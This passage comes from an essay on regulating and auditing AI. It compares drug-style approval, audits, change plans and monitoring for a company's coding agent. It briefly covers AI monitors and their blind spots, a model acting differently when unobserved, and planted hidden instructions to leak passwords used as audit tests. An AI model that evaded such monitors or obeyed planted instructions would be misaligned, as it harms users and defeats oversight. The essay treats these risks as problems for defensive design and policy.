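| Can the examiner insist on access? | Yes, including entry to the factory | Yes, to documents and the model | The law requires an audit, but the developer can change auditors | No |
| What can follow a bad result? | Refusal of approval, or court action to stop sales | Corrective measures, a fine, or an order to withdraw the model | A published report, and a lawsuit by the attorney general | Whatever the agreement lets the evaluator publish |

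The AI Office is the closest equivalent to a medicines regulator. But it can test a model only if the documents leave doubt about compliance or if it is investigating a serious risk, whereas the FDA routinely inspects factories. The AI Office also acts mostly after release, when people already depend on the model.

Illinois auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

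The state may also see less than the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the developer removes trade secrets and security details from the copy of the audit report it sends officials, and it may make the same redactions if officials ask to see the report. FDA routinely reads companies' trade secrets and must keep them confidential. That arrangement is better because an official with the power to act on a weakness needs to know how a developer guards its models, though the public may not.

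AI audits could also borrow a way to reduce auditors' conflicts of interest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the limit, even though true emissions were usually higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the reports became much more truthful and the factories polluted less. Illinois requires auditors to describe how they manage conflicts of interest, which is weaker than removing the conflict. A state could copy the Gujarat design fairly cheaply, since Illinois can already charge large developers for the cost of running the law.

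### A short file and a long record

EMA lets companies submit a report on a model and keep the records of their code checks at the factory. The same division would suit AI. For the web shop's coding agent, the company could submit the claim, the pass marks, the results for each type of task and the known failures. It would keep the 3,000 test records, the checkers' notes, and details of safeguards that would help an attacker.

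An inspector could re-examine a sample of the tests instead of reading the whole file. If the checkers had wrongly passed 5% of the tests, an inspector who re-examined 59 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The inspector would have to choose the 59 at random, after the company had submitted the file.

Records that are open to inspectors do little good where there are no inspectors, which is the case in most of the world today. There, a developer could hide its worst evidence by keeping it in those records and out of the file. The AI Office can now ask for such records, but a customer or an evaluator elsewhere needs a contract that grants access. Without one, the developer should have to put more in the file.

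A developer could at least make later inspection more trustworthy by submitting a cryptographic fingerprint of the records with the file. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the records. It reveals nothing about them, but it would no longer match if anyone changed or deleted one. It can't rule out that the records were false from the start.

### Repeated comparison with a reference

EPA requires power plants to keep comparing their emissions models with real measurements. The shop can similarly have security experts examine a random sample of the agent's changes each month. A hospital could compare an AI system's readings of scans with later biopsy results.

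The properties people worry about most have no reference method. No instrument shows whether a model would help a patient attacker build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when nobody is watching. Experts can give opinions, but if two experts agree on only 85% of cases, at least one of them is wrong in each of the remaining cases. Agreement with either expert is then poor evidence that a model is right 95% of the time. Regular audits against a bad reference could be worse than no audits if they make people less careful.

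Each audit is best tied to the specific claim it checks. Where a good reference exists, auditors should use it repeatedly. Where none exists, they can plant cases with known answers, such as a hidden instruction to leak a password, and count how often the safeguards catch them. The audit report should also list the claims that nobody could check. Illinois requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, and a reader could use those descriptions to work out part of that list.

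Timing is another difficulty. If a developer replaces its model every two months, a yearly audit covers six versions, and five of them may be out of use by the time the auditor reports. For AI, tying comparisons to model changes makes more sense, with a fixed schedule as a minimum.

### A change plan for the coding agent

Medicines regulators let a company agree in advance on how it will test a future change. The EU AI Act has a version of this for high-risk systems that keep learning in use. A substantial change normally requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider described it in the original one.

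The plan below is an invented example for the shop's agent, and no regulator has issued anything like it. The "instruction text" is the standing orders the agent reads before each task, and the "base model" is the language model the agent runs on. The outside reviewer is a security auditor who doesn't work for the shop or its supplier.

| Change | Retests before use | When the outside reviewer must agree |
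|---|---|---|
| Edited instruction text | 300 tasks with no serious flaw, plus checks that the agent stays within its permissions | Not beforehand. The reviewer reads the log of edits every quarter. |
| Further training of the same base model | 3,000 new tasks with no serious flaw, covering every type, plus a test of how many planted flaws the programmers catch | Before training, on the test plan, and before use, on the results |
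| Replaced base model | All of the above, plus new tests of the sandbox and of dangerous abilities, then a pilot in which experts examine a random sample of changes before they go live | Before the pilot, and again before ordinary use, on a rewritten assurance case |

An edit to the instructions is usually trivial, but a line such as "keep changes as short as possible" could lead the agent to leave out permission checks. If that raised the rate of serious flaws to 1%, a test of 300 tasks would reveal at least one 95% of the time. If the rate rose only to 0.2%, the test would miss the problem more often than not. Small edits also add up, so the shop should run the full 3,000 tasks after every ten edits and judge the result against the original pass mark. Any edit that mentions security or permissions should go straight to the second row.

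Even a good agent, with a true flaw rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing the 3,000-task test without a flaw. The shop would be tempted to rerun the test until the agent passed. It could instead plan a test of about 7,800 tasks that allows up to three flaws. This supports the same claim, a rate below 0.1%, and the good agent passes 45% of the time. An even larger test that allowed more flaws would pass good agents more often, but the checkers have to examine every task.

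Replacing the base model needs the most care, even if the new one is better. Suppose the old agent puts a serious flaw in 0.1% of its changes and programmers catch nine in ten, so 100 flaws reach customers per million changes. The new agent introduces half as many flaws, but its code looks so tidy that programmers catch only six in ten. The number reaching customers then doubles to 200, even though a test of the agent alone would have shown an improvement.

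Unforeseen changes are a bigger problem here than in a factory, because new AI models often have abilities that nobody planned for. The shop also has a strong incentive to call a large change small. Putting any change the plan doesn't name in the bottom row by default helps with both problems. The shop may always switch the agent off or narrow its permissions without asking, since a safety plan shouldn't slow an emergency stop. If the reviewer is late, the old version stays in use.

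### When the supplier changes the model

The shop can follow this plan only if it knows when its supplier has updated the model. It could detect some updates by rerunning a fixed set of tasks every day, as in a medicine factory.

The shop should compare the answers task by task, because two versions can get the same total score with different mistakes. Suppose it runs 200 small tasks, and the unchanged model switches between right and wrong on about four of them from one day to the next. If 16 switch overnight, chance is very unlikely to be the cause. The test would still miss a change that affects only rare tasks, and it detects a change only after the agent has been working with the changed model.

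Drug companies have the same problem with ingredients, and US rules offer a useful example. A supplier that doesn't want to show its customers how it makes an ingredient can send the details to the FDA in a confidential "drug master file". Customers refer to the file in their own applications without reading it. If the supplier changes anything in the file, it must notify each customer in writing.

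An AI supplier could lodge its training records and test results with a regulator or evaluator on the same terms. The customer would get notice of a change, and somebody competent would have seen the evidence. The notice period has to be long enough for the customer to retest. If the supplier retires the old version after 60 days and the retests take 90, the customer has to use an untested model or go without one. A large bank can probably negotiate better terms, but a small shop can't, which is an argument for a legal minimum notice period.

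A model can also become unavailable. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days. A customer with a high-stakes use needs a fallback that has already passed its tests, even if it is slower or is a team of people.

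### An independent check beside the model

An infrared probe on a tablet line doesn't depend on the model's assumptions, so it can reveal that powder has stuck to the walls. For the coding agent, the equivalent might be a program that scans for known types of flaw, or a second AI model that reads each change and flags suspicious ones.

The second model is more flexible but less independent. If it runs on the same base model as the agent, one update changes both, perhaps in the same direction, and earlier evidence about how well they work together is out of date. The shop should use a different supplier for the monitor if it can, and avoid updating both at once. If only the agent has been updated, a jump in the number of warnings is evidence that the agent's behavior has changed.

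The usual complaint is cost. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of a million changes a year, programmers have to review 20,000 false alarms. At 20 minutes each, that is nearly four people's full-time work. Four salaries would be far too much to spend on checking spelling corrections but reasonable for code that controls who can read customers' data, and the shop can point the monitor at that code alone. The more worrying objection is that people stop paying attention when nearly every alarm is false. The shop can check for this by planting flaws, and it should treat a fall in the share caught as a failure of the whole system.

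### Should advanced AI need approval?

All four practices work better if someone has the power to refuse approval. Some people therefore want an agency that approves advanced AI models before release, as the FDA approves drugs.

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safe before sale* that regulators of large AI models should learn from the FDA by making developers prove safety and by scrutinising models throughout their lives, with approval at key stages. The following year, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether this approach suits AI in *An FDA for AI?*. They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They found several problems with applying it to AI. The product is hard to define, many of the harms are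 too uncertain to assign probabilities to, and responsibility is spread over many companies. They thought that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of regulation could remove some of these obstacles.

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is sceptical of new rules and finds it more practical to require tests of internal models before a lab uses them to build successors. But Lorica asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough.

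A drug trial compares patients who got the drug with patients who didn't, and an AI agency would have no equivalent for rare catastrophes. But FDA didn't have all its methods at the start either. In 1962 Congress required proof that drugs work, and in 1970 FDA spelled out what counts as a well-controlled trial. An agency's power to approve products can push companies to develop the tests it needs. However, early AI approvals would rest on thin evidence, and the public might think the evidence was stronger than it was.

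Another difficulty is that developers can release models faster than FDA reviews drugs. FDA's standard review of a new drug takes at least ten months. A developer that releases a model every two months would have five newer ones by the time the first was approved. An agency could approve a model together with its safeguards and a change plan, so that only changes in the bottom row needed a full review. This would also partly address Carpenter and Ezell's worry about defining the product. This approach wouldn't help much if every release had a new base model, and the reviews would have to be far shorter than FDA's.

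An agency also needs people who understand the models, and such people are scarce. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to putting California's AI law into practice. By the time it came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, an adviser had moved to OpenAI, and another writer had joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. FDA approved most of the 15 process-model applications ahead of schedule, which suggests that a regulator with expertise needn't be slow, but FDA had decades to build that expertise.

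Several proposals would bring expert oversight used in other industries to AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, as happens at large banks and nuclear plants. Permanent examiners would see decisions while there is still time to change them, which a yearly auditor can't, but working every day with the people they judge could weaken their independence.

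The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require independent audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill, CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A rival draft from Anthropic also requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Gujarat case makes that prediction hard to dismiss. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a court to block a model. The court must weigh the harm of blocking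 the model but isn't told to weigh the harm of releasing it. This is nearly the reverse of FDA's system, where the company has to make the case. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals will deal with some of the other criticisms.

Singer and colleagues defend California's middle course, which lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies some power to check it. They argue that acting too early could lock in bad rules while waiting could leave people exposed, so a law should first produce evidence. This is sensible as a first stage, but it depends on government bodies being able to check the evidence in practice, and Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

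Rasser wants a permanent agency with emergency powers, and uses the June shutdown to answer the objection that companies or politicians would capture it. The shutdown order followed a warning that Amazon's chief executive had passed to the Treasury secretary, and according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specifics about the danger. Rasser is right that a system without an agency can be captured too. This doesn't prove an agency would do better, but an agency would at least have to give reasons, and it could start with a milder measure than a worldwide shutdown.

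The cost of delay depends on how good the review is. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion of benefits a month, a review takes three months, and a disaster would cost $100 billion. If the review would prevent half of such disasters, it pays for itself when the chance of one is above

3 / (0.5 × 100) = 6%

If it would prevent only one in ten, the chance has to be above 30%. For a disaster that costs $1 trillion, the two figures fall to 0.6% and 3%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out benefits that are hard to price, such as fixes for security holes that a delayed model would have helped make. They also leave out the care developers might take because they know a review is coming.
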